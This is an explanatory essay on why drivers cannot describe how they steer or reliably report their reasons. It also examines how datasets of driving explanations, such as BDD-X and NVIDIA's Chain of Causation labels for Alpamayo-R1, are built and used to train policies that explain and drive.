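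A simpler explanation is that drivers on a straight road may just let go of the wheel, since steering wheels tend to centre themselves. *Naïve Physics in Vehicle Steering Control* (Xu, Wallis and Cloete, 2014) removed that option by using a circular road, where drivers have to hold the wheel at an angle constantly. The thesis reports that, with vision, the 12 drivers analysed had a heading error of about 1 degree after the lane change, the same as in ordinary driving round the circle. Without vision, the error averaged 41 degrees and was strongly biased toward the side of the lane change.

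Researchers also disagree about how the length of the blackout affects the results. In *Precognitive Control*, a 1985 simulator study, Godthelp blanked the view for one second during the first steering movement, and drivers still changed lanes about as well as usual. Zhao and Warren later suggested that Wallis's drivers failed because they had to steer blind for longer. Xu replies that a short blackout covers only the first half of the manoeuvre, so Godthelp's drivers could see again when the return movement was due. If the errors of Wallis's drivers had only built up over time, they should also have gone in both directions.

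The direct evidence that drivers think of the wheel as a rate control is weaker. Xu built a simulated car that actually slid sideways while a program kept its heading in line with the road, and asked six people to hold their lane in it. They were off by 0.61 metres on average, compared with 0.44 in the normal car. The difference was not statistically significant, but with six drivers only a large difference would have been.

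### Steering by feel

A more serious objection is that drivers in a real car can also feel the seat push them sideways and sense the turn through their inner ear. A simulator reproduces these sensations poorly or not at all. If drivers normally use them to correct the error, the error seen in the experiments may be largely a product of the simulator.

Xu tested this with 17 drivers on a closed site in a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h. An experimenter in the passenger seat worked the pedals, and the driver wore glasses that could shut off the view. The measure was the return ratio, the share of the heading change that the driver undoes:

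$$\text{return ratio} = \frac{H_{\text{peak}} - H_{\text{final}}}{H_{\text{peak}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{peak}}$ is the largest heading angle during the manoeuvre and $H_{\text{final}}$ is the angle at the end. A ratio of 1 means the car ended up parallel to the road, and 0 means the driver made no return movement. Without vision, the ratio was 0.16 in the simulator before the real-car test, 1.06 in the real car, and 0.31 in the simulator afterwards.

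The objection is largely right, because drivers who couldn't see still made the return movement in a moving car. They often misjudged its size, though, and the ratio varied about two and a half times as much from trial to trial as it did with vision. Xu suggests that they may expect two sideways pushes in opposite directions, and steer until they have felt both. Not everyone makes the error in simulators, either. Xu picked the 17 participants from people who had made it, after excluding 10 of the 41 volunteers because they undid at least half of the turn in the dark. Some of those ten may have heard about the experiments, which the laboratory had been running for years.

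Drivers still could not use the skill without the feedback. Back in the simulator, they again left out most of the return movement. Mars's account, on 99% Invisible, of Cloete's own real-car test differs from the thesis on one point. Mars says drivers made the error on their first few blind runs and then gradually improved, while the thesis reports ratios that rose and fell from trial to trial. But in his account, too, the drivers went back to miming the corner turn afterwards.

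People can learn how a steering wheel behaves, at least in simple conditions. In *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, van Helvert, Selen and colleagues (2025) had 26 people sit on a sled that moved sideways in darkness and steer it to a remembered target, while varying how strongly the sled responded to the wheel. People relied on the previous trial more when the response drifted gradually, making one trial a good guide to the next, than when it varied at random. They seem to have learned to predict the sled's motion. But the wheel's angle set the sled's sideways speed, which is the rate control that drivers wrongly attribute to cars. The researchers chose it partly because it feels intuitive and most like real driving.

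### Where drivers look

If seeing the road normally prompts the return movement, it should be possible to find out which part of the road prompts it. *The role of gaze and road edge information during high-speed locomotion* (Kountouriotis, Floyd and colleagues, 2011) reviews the main attempts. In 1994, Land and Lee recorded where a few drivers looked on a winding road and found that they spent much of their time looking at the tangent point, where the line of sight just touches the inside edge of the bend. *Eye movements coordinated with steering benefit performance even when vision is denied* (2007) adds that drivers look there some time before they turn the wheel.

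The tangent point is useful because of its geometry. If a driver follows a bend of radius $R$ at a distance $d$ from the inside edge, and sees the tangent point at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, then

$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{d}{R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{R} \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2d}.$$

On a 60-metre bend, 1.5 metres from the edge, the angle is about 13 degrees. One glance therefore gives a driver who knows her distance from the edge enough information to work out how sharp the bend is. Presumably no driver would mention squaring an angle if asked how she took the bend.

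A year later, Land and Horwood showed drivers only narrow strips of a simulated road, each one degree high. With only a far strip, drivers steered smoothly but strayed from their position in the lane. With only a near strip, they kept their position better but steered jerkily. With both, they drove accurately. Drivers seemed to use the far road to see what curve was coming and the near road to judge how far out of position they were.

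Cloete and Wallis challenged this result in 2011 because the simulator's slow refresh rate may have caused much of the effect. Kountouriotis and colleagues accept this possibility but still consider the division of labour plausible, and their own experiments support a version of it. Nine drivers followed a bend whose edges the researchers faded or removed, and steered worse as the edges faded. Having to keep their eyes on a point off to one side biased their steering predictably, and more so when the edges were faint. This suggests that drivers combine feedback from the nearby edges with information from wherever they are looking.

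Researchers also disagree about whether the tangent point is special. Wilkie and colleagues argue that drivers look at the place they want to pass through in a second or two. In one of their experiments, people looked toward the tangent point only when their path took them close to the inside edge. This matters when training a policy on recordings of drivers' gaze, because looking at a spot on the kerb may only mean that the driver intends to pass near it.

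Where a driver looks can also cause her to steer a certain way without being part of her reason for it. Readinger and colleagues found in 2002 that people driving on a straight road drifted toward the point they were looking at. They drifted the same way when the researchers reversed the steering, so their arms were not just following their eyes. A driver who keeps glancing at a cyclist on the verge might therefore edge toward him, even though she wants to stay clear of him.

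Even information that drivers can report may not guide their steering. In *When flow is not enough*, Xu and Wallis (2018) had people change lanes with only optic flow (the streaming of texture past a moving observer) available. The participants left out the return movement, even though the thesis version of this work confirmed that they could judge their heading accurately from such displays.

### Judging one's own steering

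Drivers should find it easier to say how well they steered than how they did it. In *Metacognitive judgements of perceptual-motor steering performance*, Mole, Jersakova and colleagues (2018) tested how well 64 people, nearly all of them licensed drivers, could judge their own steering. Each person steered round 24 simulated bends for seven seconds each, at 12 or 18 metres per second, trying to stay inside a marked zone 30 or 50 centimetres wide. After each bend, they estimated the percentage of time they had spent in the zone. Half also heard a beep whenever they crossed its edge.

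The estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and most were too low. This is surprising because drivers are known to rate themselves above average. Estimates that are always too low can still rise and fall with actual performance, so the researchers also correlated each person's estimates with their actual results. The average correlation was 0.36 at the lower speed and 0.50 at the higher one, so actual performance accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in the estimates. These correlations are rough because each rests on only six bends per person.

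When people couldn't tell how well they had steered, they apparently guessed from the conditions. Those without the beeps rated themselves higher on slow bends, even after the analysis controlled for how well they had steered. The beeps improved steering and made people rely less on speed when judging it, but their estimates did not track their actual performance significantly better. People who can't reliably tell whether they were inside a half-metre zone a few seconds ago are unlikely to know which visual cue kept them there.

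### Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers

Michael Polanyi gave the best-known statement of the general idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to what they add up to, and loses track of the whole if she turns her attention to the cues. In the same way, a driver relies on the feel of the wheel while attending to where the car is going.

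Polanyi also remarked that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. Conversely, the lane-change experiments show that years of skilled driving had not taught the participants the theory, and some had apparently picked up a false one.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave an account of how this comes about, most fully in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They describe five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent performer, proficient performer and expert. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which is hard to put into a rule. A competent driver on a motorway exit chooses what to pay attention to and works out whether to brake. A proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast, but still has to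 decide what to do. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

On this account, the expert no longer follows the rules, even unconsciously. The brothers used this to argue against expert systems, programs that engineers built from rules they collected by interviewing experts. An expert who has to state her rules will fall back on the ones she learned as a beginner, so a program built from those rules will drive like a beginner.

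The steering results fit the claim that experts can't supply the rules, but not the claim that they started with them. If learners began with a rule for changing lanes and later outgrew it, they should be able to recall it, but the rule most people mime is wrong. This part of the skill may never have been explicit. In a small pilot study, Xu found that people could parallel park reasonably well in a simulator without vision, although parking, like changing lanes, needs a return movement. Learners often memorize parking as a sequence of wheel turns, which might explain why people do better at it than at changing lanes. But the participants also did fairly well at changing lanes in reverse, which hardly anyone learns as a sequence of turns.

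### Describing the skill from outside

A skill that its owner can't describe may still be open to description by someone else. Polanyi himself gave the formula by which a cyclist stays upright, while insisting that cyclists don't know it and wouldn't ride any better if they did. Researchers have done the same for steering. The best-known example is the two-point model that Salvucci and Gray published in 2004:

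$$\dot\delta = k_f\,\dot\theta_f + k_n\,\dot\theta_n + k_I\,\theta_n$$

In the model, the driver watches a far point and a near point on the road, and $\theta_f$ and $\theta_n$ are their directions relative to where the car is heading. Under the first two terms, she turns the wheel when either point drifts across her view. Under the third, she keeps turning it until the near point is straight ahead. The three constants $k$ set how strongly each term affects her steering.

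To change lanes, the simulated driver only has to move both points into the new lane. The near point is now off to the right, so the wheel turns right. As the car turns, the points drift left across the view, which brings the wheel back and past the centre. The equation produces this return movement without a separate rule for it. As Xu notes, the same strategy would also work in a car that slid sideways. A driver who steers like this doesn't need to know which kind of car she has, which would explain how someone can change lanes well with a mistaken idea of how it works. It would also explain why she needs to see, since there are no points to follow in the dark.

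Salvucci and Gray reported that the model's lane changes resembled those of human drivers. This doesn't prove that drivers use these two points, because other models can produce similar steering from different cues. *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*, for instance, gets comparable results from the flow of the road across the eye. The Dreyfus brothers could also reply that behaviour can fit an equation without anyone following it as a rule. That seems correct, but an engineer can still use the equation to predict where the car will go.

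Whether a driver is aware of a movement matters for explaining it by reasons. A driver who has just changed lanes can say she did so because the lorry in front was slow. If someone asks why she then turned the wheel to the left, she may well deny that she did. On Anscombe's account, that turn has a cause but no reason, since the driver did not know she was making it. Some steering movements do have reasons, as when a driver deliberately swings out wide to give a cyclist more room. But for most small corrections, the driver may have no reason she could report, even if researchers can discover the mechanism.

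An expert driver has no reason for each turn of the wheel, so a policy that copies her steering hasn't lost one. The policy can still have the wrong mechanism. An engineer could test for this by hiding the near or the far road from the policy's camera, much as Land and Horwood did with people, and comparing how the steering changes. Asking the driver to annotate each turn would be less useful, because she would mostly have to make up the reasons.

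## Why drivers' own reports of their reasons are unreliable

A driver who can't describe how she turns the wheel can usually say why she braked, gave way or overtook. If an engineer asks why she slowed at a crosswalk, she will answer at once. Her answer will probably make sense even if she has forgotten the real reason, because she knows why people usually slow at crosswalks.

### Inferring a reason instead of observing it

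Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for a reason judge which causes would be plausible, rather than remembering how they decided. The weave of a stocking, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Such answers can still be correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. One of their examples is a driver who says she stopped because the light started to change.

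They tested this idea with Nancy Bellows in a study where women read a long file about a fictional applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts between readers, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced her ratings. The researchers could calculate the real influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had received different facts. They also asked outsiders, who never saw the file, to guess how such facts would affect them.

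The table shows correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and real influence | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders guessed it equally well (0.98). On the other three qualities, the readers were hardly ever right, yet they still agreed closely with the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter standard for awareness, under which a person's report is evidence that she observed the cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who knows the general situation.

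We could compare a driver's explanation with a passenger's. If both say that the car slowed for the pedestrian, they may well be right, but the driver has told us nothing that the passenger couldn't. A hired annotator who explains other people's driving from a video would also tell us nothing that a passenger couldn't.

People can even explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including trials where people said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most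 26%.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some people cited a feature that only the substituted face had, so it can't have been their reason. Others cited a feature of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now looking at was solemn. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar result for jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

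None of these experiments involved driving, and they don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons for choices they did make. Choosing between strangers' faces matters much less than deciding whether to overtake. Still, people explained swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as real ones, which is a reason not to judge reports by how they sound.

Psychologists have also disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant data and concluded that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied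 the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. So we can't use these experiments to estimate how often drivers are wrong about their reasons, but they do show that a driver's plausible explanation may still be wrong.

### Driving without remembering it

Even a driver who tries to remember may find little to recall. Richards and Charlton (2020), in *Forgotten or never consciously processed?*, had 38 people drive familiar local roads in a simulator for about 20 minutes. The researchers asked questions about four locations on the route, such as whether the driver had stopped there and whether a pedestrian had been present. Some drivers answered within a second of passing each location, some after 20 or 45 seconds, and some only at the end of the drive.

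Accuracy was between 68% and 70% for the first three groups and 51% for those who answered at the end of the drive. It also depended on the question. Accuracy on whether the driver had stopped was between 82% and 89% in every group. Accuracy on whether there had been a vehicle ahead fell from 92% immediately after the location to 78% after 45 seconds and 59% at the end.

Drivers also remembered cyclists who hadn't been there. None appeared at any of the four locations, but 27% of the answers given at the end of the drive reported one. Richards and Charlton think drivers were remembering cyclists from elsewhere on the route. A driver who says after a trip that she slowed for a cyclist may therefore have seen the cyclist on a different street. Each group had only about nine drivers, though, and those questioned during the drive may have paid more attention because they expected further questions.

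Practice on a particular road makes this problem worse. In *Driving without awareness*, Charlton and Starkey (2011) had people drive the same simulated road regularly for 12 weeks. The drivers' speed and lane position became steadier, and they found the driving easier. In a later experiment, reported in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) had 29 people drive a simulated rural road in 20 sessions over about three months. They asked the drivers to sound the horn and name anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, and sometimes changed the road without warning.

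By the fifth or sixth session, drivers volunteered that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". In the nineteenth session, only 21% of them reported a new sign warning of pedestrians, compared with 63% of people who drove the road in a single visit. Only one of the regular drivers reported that the text on a direction sign had changed from English to German. But 92% reported that the centre line had disappeared, up from 83% in the third session, and they noticed it from further away. Practice seems to have narrowed what they noticed to vehicles they were looking out for and things that helped them guide the car.

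The most practised driver on a road is probably the best one to copy, but she may remember less about the drive than a visitor would, which would make it harder to learn her reasons by asking her. In *Route familiarity breeds inattention*, drivers who knew the route were slower to notice pedestrians, but this difference disappeared when the researchers made them focus on the driving.

Drivers can also forget something important within seconds of looking at it. In a study described by the University of Nottingham, on 11 occasions drivers looked straight at an oncoming motorcycle but couldn't remember it a few seconds later. The researchers suggest that whatever a driver looks at next, before pulling out, may overwrite the motorcycle in memory. A driver may therefore sincerely say the road was clear even though an eye tracker shows that she looked at the motorcycle.

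Drivers remember frightening events for longer, but they forget most of those too. For *Forgetting near accidents*, Chapman and Underwood collected reports of more than 7,000 journeys by 70 drivers over a year, including over 400 near-accidents. After up to two weeks, drivers no longer reported an estimated 80% of the near-accidents. They were more likely to remember serious ones and ones they admitted were their fault. Drivers' reasons in such rare situations would be especially useful for training a policy. But if researchers collected explanations every two weeks, drivers would already have forgotten most of these events, and the ones they remembered would not be representative.

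### Steps that experts leave out

Experts may also leave things out because they no longer have to think about them. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked novice and expert golfers how to putt in general and what they had done on a particular putt. The experts remembered little about particular putts. In a follow-up, *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, golfers putted while listening for a target word. The experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did without the listening task, and they later recognized more of the words than the novices did. Apparently putting took so little of their attention that they could also attend to the words.

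Experienced golfers remembered much more about their putts when they used an oddly shaped and weighted putter, but the second task now made them less accurate. This suggests that an expert driver might explain more about her driving when the car or road is unfamiliar, although she would then be driving differently.

Putting is closer to steering than to deciding whether to overtake. Better evidence about decisions comes from cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for drawing out the knowledge and choices behind skilled work. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) used it to study how surgeons teach an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared what each said with a list of 46 steps, compiled from interviews with those three and three other surgeons. Although the experts were trying to teach the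 full procedure, on average they left out about half of the actions and nearly three quarters of the decisions. The second figure is rough because the list contained only five decisions.

A driver could leave out decisions in a similar way. She might say that she slowed because a pedestrian was about to cross, without mentioning that she checked her mirror and saw nobody close behind. She would have braked earlier and more gently if a lorry had been following her. Her answer would be true, but a policy built around it could brake too sharply in front of a lorry.

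Experts can still report some of their thoughts, however. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson asked golfers to think aloud as they putted, to test whether skill reduces conscious thought. The more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts overall than the less skilled ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said about the mechanics of the stroke. If driving is similar, an expert may have a lot to say about her plans but little about how she carries them out. That would fit the lane-change experiments, where drivers knew which lane they wanted but not how they got there.

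### Talking while driving

Asking the driver to speak as she drives would reduce forgetting, but speech is slow. At two and a half words a second, a ten-word explanation takes four seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres and a camera recording ten frames a second captures 40 frames. If the driver brakes first and explains afterwards, someone has to decide which frames the explanation belongs to. She may also have inferred the explanation from having just braked.

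Describing an action can also change how well a person performs it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), golfers learned a putt and then spent five minutes either describing what they had done or doing an unrelated verbal task. Skilled golfers who had described the putt then needed about twice as many attempts to reach the required standard as those who had done the other task. Describing it had no such effect on less skilled golfers. This is only indirect evidence about commentary, since the golfers spoke between putts and drivers would speak during the manoeuvre.

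In *Producing a Commentary Slows Concurrent Hazard Perception Responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014), people who gave a running commentary while watching driving videos responded to hazards more slowly than people who watched in silence. In later work, the same researchers found that the delay remained after practice. This suggests that a demonstration with commentary may record somewhat worse driving, though a delay in pressing a button during a video isn't the same as a delay in braking.

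### When verbal reports are reliable

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the main defence of verbal reports in the early 1980s. They distinguished saying thoughts aloud as they occur from explaining them. If a person is already thinking in words, she only has to speak them. If she is attending to something like an image, she also has to find words for it, which may slow her down but shouldn't change what she thinks next. But to explain an action, she has to work out an answer she may not have been thinking about.

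On this view, many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from asking the wrong question. The shopper saw only one arrangement of the stockings. Asking whether position had influenced her means asking what she would have chosen from a different arrangement, and she could not learn that from her thoughts at the time. She might still have reported correctly what she was looking at as she chose. Ericsson and Simon also accept reports given immediately after a short task, while the thoughts are still in memory, but expect later reports to be less complete.

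There is good evidence that thinking aloud has little effect on how well people perform. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently, and found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which was indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing did change their performance, usually for the better. But all of these procedures tended to slow people down, which matters more in driving than in solving a puzzle because a driver approaching a crosswalk can't take a few extra seconds.

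Commentary driving is a practical version of this idea. Police driving instructors in Britain have long used it. The driver says what she can see, what might happen and what she plans to do about it, for example "pedestrian at the kerb, may step out, easing off". If she gives this explanation before her foot moves, she can't have inferred it from her own braking.

Commentary can also make people drive better. In *Commentary Training Improves Responsiveness to Hazards in a Driving Simulator*, Crundall and colleagues (2010) trained one group of learner drivers to give commentaries and compared them with an untrained group. The trained drivers had fewer crashes and braked earlier for hazards. This is compatible with the finding that speaking slows people's responses, because the benefit of training can appear after the driver has stopped speaking.

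Better driving doesn't show that the commentary is accurate, however. Looking for hazards and naming them may be good practice even if the driver sometimes brakes for something she hasn't named. To find out whether commentary changes the driving they hope to explain, researchers can record the same driver on the same route with and without it and compare her braking. If commentary makes her safer, they may prefer to copy the driving that came with it.

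Structured interviews can recover some of what commentary and ordinary questions miss. The interviewer goes through the event in order and asks at each point what the expert noticed, what else she could have done and how she chose. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, surgeons described 44% of the 46 steps without prompting and still only 66% with it. The researchers compiled the list of steps from interviews with surgeons, so it couldn't include anything that none of them could describe.

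An interviewer could replay a driver's own recording and pause it just before she braked. The replay would help her remember, but it would also show her a plausible reason that she may not have noticed at the time. In experiments on other tasks, people who gave reports afterwards forgot or made up a substantial amount. A careful interviewer would therefore ask the driver what she remembers before showing her the video, ask again afterwards, and keep the two answers separate.

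### Which answers to trust

Drivers' answers about what they intended deserve the most trust. Even Nisbett and Wilson, who are sceptical of self-reports, accept that people know things about their own attention, plans and intentions that an observer doesn't. A driver who was pulling over to let an ambulance past can say so, while a passenger might think she was parking. The evidence from driving is limited, but stopping was the only thing that Richards and Charlton's drivers remembered equally well at every delay. In about 16% of the answers given immediately after a location, though, drivers wrongly said they had stopped. It is probably also better to ask about an intention before the driver sees the outcome, because people in the choice blindness experiments sometimes defended an outcome they never intended.

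A driver's answers about what she saw are reliable for less than a minute, and more so for the vehicle in front than for people on the pavement. They are also the easiest answers to check. A camera can show whether there was a cyclist, and an eye tracker can show whether the driver looked at him. Neither can show whether she noticed him, so her report is still useful, especially if she gave it at the time. Treating her silence as evidence that something didn't matter is risky, because people don't report everything that affects them.

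A driver's answers about what would have changed her action matter most for explaining a policy, but they deserve the least trust because she has to predict what she would have done in a situation that didn't happen. She can probably do this well when there is an explicit rule, such as stopping at a red light. She is likely to do worse with influences that don't seem like good reasons. In experiments on helping strangers, Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help when others were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference. A driver may similarly deny that she pulled out into a smaller gap because someone was waiting behind her. She may also fail to mention things that weren't there, such as an oncoming lorry that would have stopped her from overtaking.

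Researchers can use a simulator to test what drivers say they would have done. Suppose a driver says she slowed for a pedestrian and would not have slowed for the speed bump alone. She can drive the same street several times, with the pedestrian removed on some runs and the bump removed on others. Before the runs begin, a passenger can also predict when she will slow down. If the driver's predictions are more accurate than the passenger's, she knows something about her own reasons that an outsider would have missed.

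## Writing reasons into training data and policies

Training a driving policy takes hundreds of thousands of examples, and testing one driver's reasons in a simulator takes hours, so people who build datasets of driving reasons rarely ask the driver. Instead, another person, or increasingly a language model, infers the driver's probable reasons from a recording of the drive. Engineers then train a policy to produce similar explanations as well as drive.

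### Early datasets

The best-known early example is BDD-X, a dataset of about 77 hours of dashcam video that Jinkyu Kim and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2018. Kim's team asked crowd workers who knew American traffic rules to imagine they were driving instructors and describe what the driver in each video was doing and why. In the same year, the Honda Research Institute released 104 hours of driving from the San Francisco Bay Area. Its annotators chose causes from a fixed list instead of writing sentences, so they could attribute a stop to a red light, congestion or a crossing pedestrian.

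Kim's team also distinguished rationalizations, which justify behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which reflect the internal state that produced the behaviour. They wanted introspective explanations from their model, so they trained the part that wrote sentences to attend to the same regions of the image as the part that controlled the car. The sentences it learned from were still rationalizations of someone else's driving, because the crowd workers who wrote them had seen only the video.

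Later datasets are much larger, mainly because researchers use language models to help write them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, criticizes many of their explanations. Some are only advice to be cautious and don't name anything the driver did. Others include sunny weather or a wide road, which did not affect the driver's decision. Annotators often watched the whole clip before writing, so they also cited events from after the driver had acted. NVIDIA's researchers call this causal confusion too, although here the mistake is in the label rather than in a learned policy.

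### How Chain of Causation labels a drive

NVIDIA's alternative is a labelling procedure called Chain of Causation. Human annotators follow these steps:

1. **Clip selection.** A program picks out 20-second clips in which the driver makes a clear decision. Most of the scenarios it looks for are reactive, such as slowing for a car ahead. Others involve watching and preparing, such as driving past a pedestrian who is letting the car go first.
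2. **Keyframe.** In a reactive scenario, the keyframe is usually half a second before the car starts to slow or move sideways. If a traffic light changes later than that, the keyframe is the moment it changes.
3. **Possible causes.** The annotator watches only the two seconds before the keyframe and lists whatever might have influenced the driver. This could be a pedestrian, a sign, a speed bump or the route she has to follow.
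4. **Decision.** The annotator then watches the next six seconds and rejects the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe. Otherwise she picks the driver's first decision from a closed list, which has seven options for speed and eight for sideways movement. She can pick at most one of each.
5. **Explanation.** She writes a short text that links the decision to causes she has already listed. She can't add a cause that she noticed only in the later footage.

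A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10% to 20% of them again. They send back explanations that are circular or name the wrong cause. They also prefer immediate causes to background ones. For example, if the car stops behind another car in a queue at a red light, the label should cite the car ahead rather than the light.

People label only about a tenth of the data this way. For the rest, a program classifies the car's motion ten times a second and places a keyframe wherever the motion changes. A large model such as GPT-5 then labels each keyframe. It looks for causes in the two seconds before the keyframe and identifies the decision from the six seconds after it and the car's recorded path.

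The motion labels are more detailed than the decisions. For example, the program might label a lane change to the left as steering left, briefly steering right to straighten the car, and then going straight.

To evaluate the labels, NVIDIA's researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered the decision, whether the label included the causes, and whether the causes explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human graders 92% of the time. On the questions about causes, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form explanations. If the maximum score is 100%, the free-form explanations can't have scored more than 43%.

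Some of that improvement is expected, because the procedure requires annotators to state a decision and its causes, and the questions cover exactly those things. The 92% also measures only agreement between the human graders and GPT-5, who could agree that a label was good even if the driver had braked for another reason.

### Labelling the crosswalk

Suppose the driver in the crosswalk example begins to brake eight seconds into the clip. The keyframe is at 7.5 seconds, so the annotator watches from 5.5 to 7.5 seconds. She sees the speed bump and the pedestrian at the kerb, and can list both as possible causes.

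She then watches until 13.5 seconds and has to choose one decision. "Yield" covers slowing for pedestrians, and "speed adaptation" covers slowing for bumps. If the car stops and the pedestrian crosses, she will choose "yield". If the car only slows down and the pedestrian stays put, either choice would fit. The quality checks would not rule out either one, because both causes are immediate and would explain the braking.

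The annotator will probably choose the pedestrian, and she will be right about this driver. But she would probably write the same label for a driver who had slowed only for the bump. To tell the two drivers apart, she would need to see how each drives over a bump when nobody is waiting, and the procedure doesn't call for comparing clips of the same driver. The rule of one decision also hides mixed reasons, because a driver who slowed partly for each would get a label that mentions only one.

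The two-second window prevents annotators from using hindsight to find causes, but it also excludes earlier causes. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in two seconds. If the driver saw a school sign 60 metres before braking, the sign falls outside the window. The annotator then has to mark the cause as unobserved or choose something visible instead. The annotator also cannot see that the driver checked the mirror, or that the driver would have braked differently with a lorry behind the car.

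The label is therefore an outsider's inference, like the passenger's guess in the earlier comparison. This may not matter much to a company that wants a safe policy. If a driver slowed for the bump and never noticed the pedestrian, "yield to the pedestrian" was not her reason, but it is still good advice for the policy. The difference does matter for explaining the policy by the expert's reasons, because the training data contains reasons that the annotator inferred.

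### Training a policy to explain and drive

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model. Its language model first writes an explanation, and then a smaller network, the action expert, generates the path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces the fixed prompt, an instruction to output the reasoning and then the future path.

The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. The action expert doesn't predict their positions directly, because NVIDIA's researchers found that noise in recorded positions made training harder. Instead, it predicts an acceleration $a_i$ and a curvature $\kappa_i$ (how sharply the car turns) for each point. A simple model of the car's motion converts these into speeds $v_i$ and headings $\theta_i$:

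$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} \approx \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t$$

Here $\Delta t$ is 0.1 seconds. The action expert starts with random values and refines them over several steps. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the expert can use everything the language model has stored about the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation.

Training begins with ordinary imitation. With $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the explanation and $a$ for the driver's recorded motion, we can write the loss as

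$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z \mid o) + \log \pi(a \mid z, o)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for writing what the annotator wrote. The second rewards the model, given the annotator's text, for driving as the driver did. The model therefore imitates different people in its writing and its driving.

The second term gives the model some incentive to use the text. The annotator chose the word "yield" after watching the next six seconds, so the word gives information about the path the model has to predict. The cause is probably less useful. If the text already includes "yield", adding that the car yields to a pedestrian gives little more information about the path, especially if the pedestrian is visible in the images.

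*Alpamayo-R1* lists weaknesses that remain after this stage. The model may learn mistakes in the automatic labels, or memorize common explanations that don't carry over to new scenes. Its explanations may include things that aren't in the scene. Its text and path can also contradict each other. In one example, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never continued.

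### Does explaining improve the driving?

NVIDIA's researchers tested whether explanations help by training versions of the model on the same recordings with and without them. An intermediate version named the car's motion, such as "gentle decelerate", before producing a path but gave no reasons. In the open-loop tests, each model proposed six paths, and the researchers scored only the one closest to the driver's. The table gives that path's ADE in metres over about six seconds.

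| Test | Path only | Motion and path | Explanation and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Larger model, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Smaller model, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Smaller model, with route, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Explanations helped in every test, and most in the difficult scenes, where they reduced the error by nearly 13%. But naming the motion without giving a reason produced about half of that improvement. Telling the smaller path-only model which route to follow reduced its error by 14%, more than explanations did in any of these tests.

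The closed-loop results are less clear. The researchers ran 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator, with other road users repeating their recorded movements. The model that wrote explanations left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction. That is a difference of about one scenario out of 75, and the reported uncertainty on each figure is two or three percentage points.

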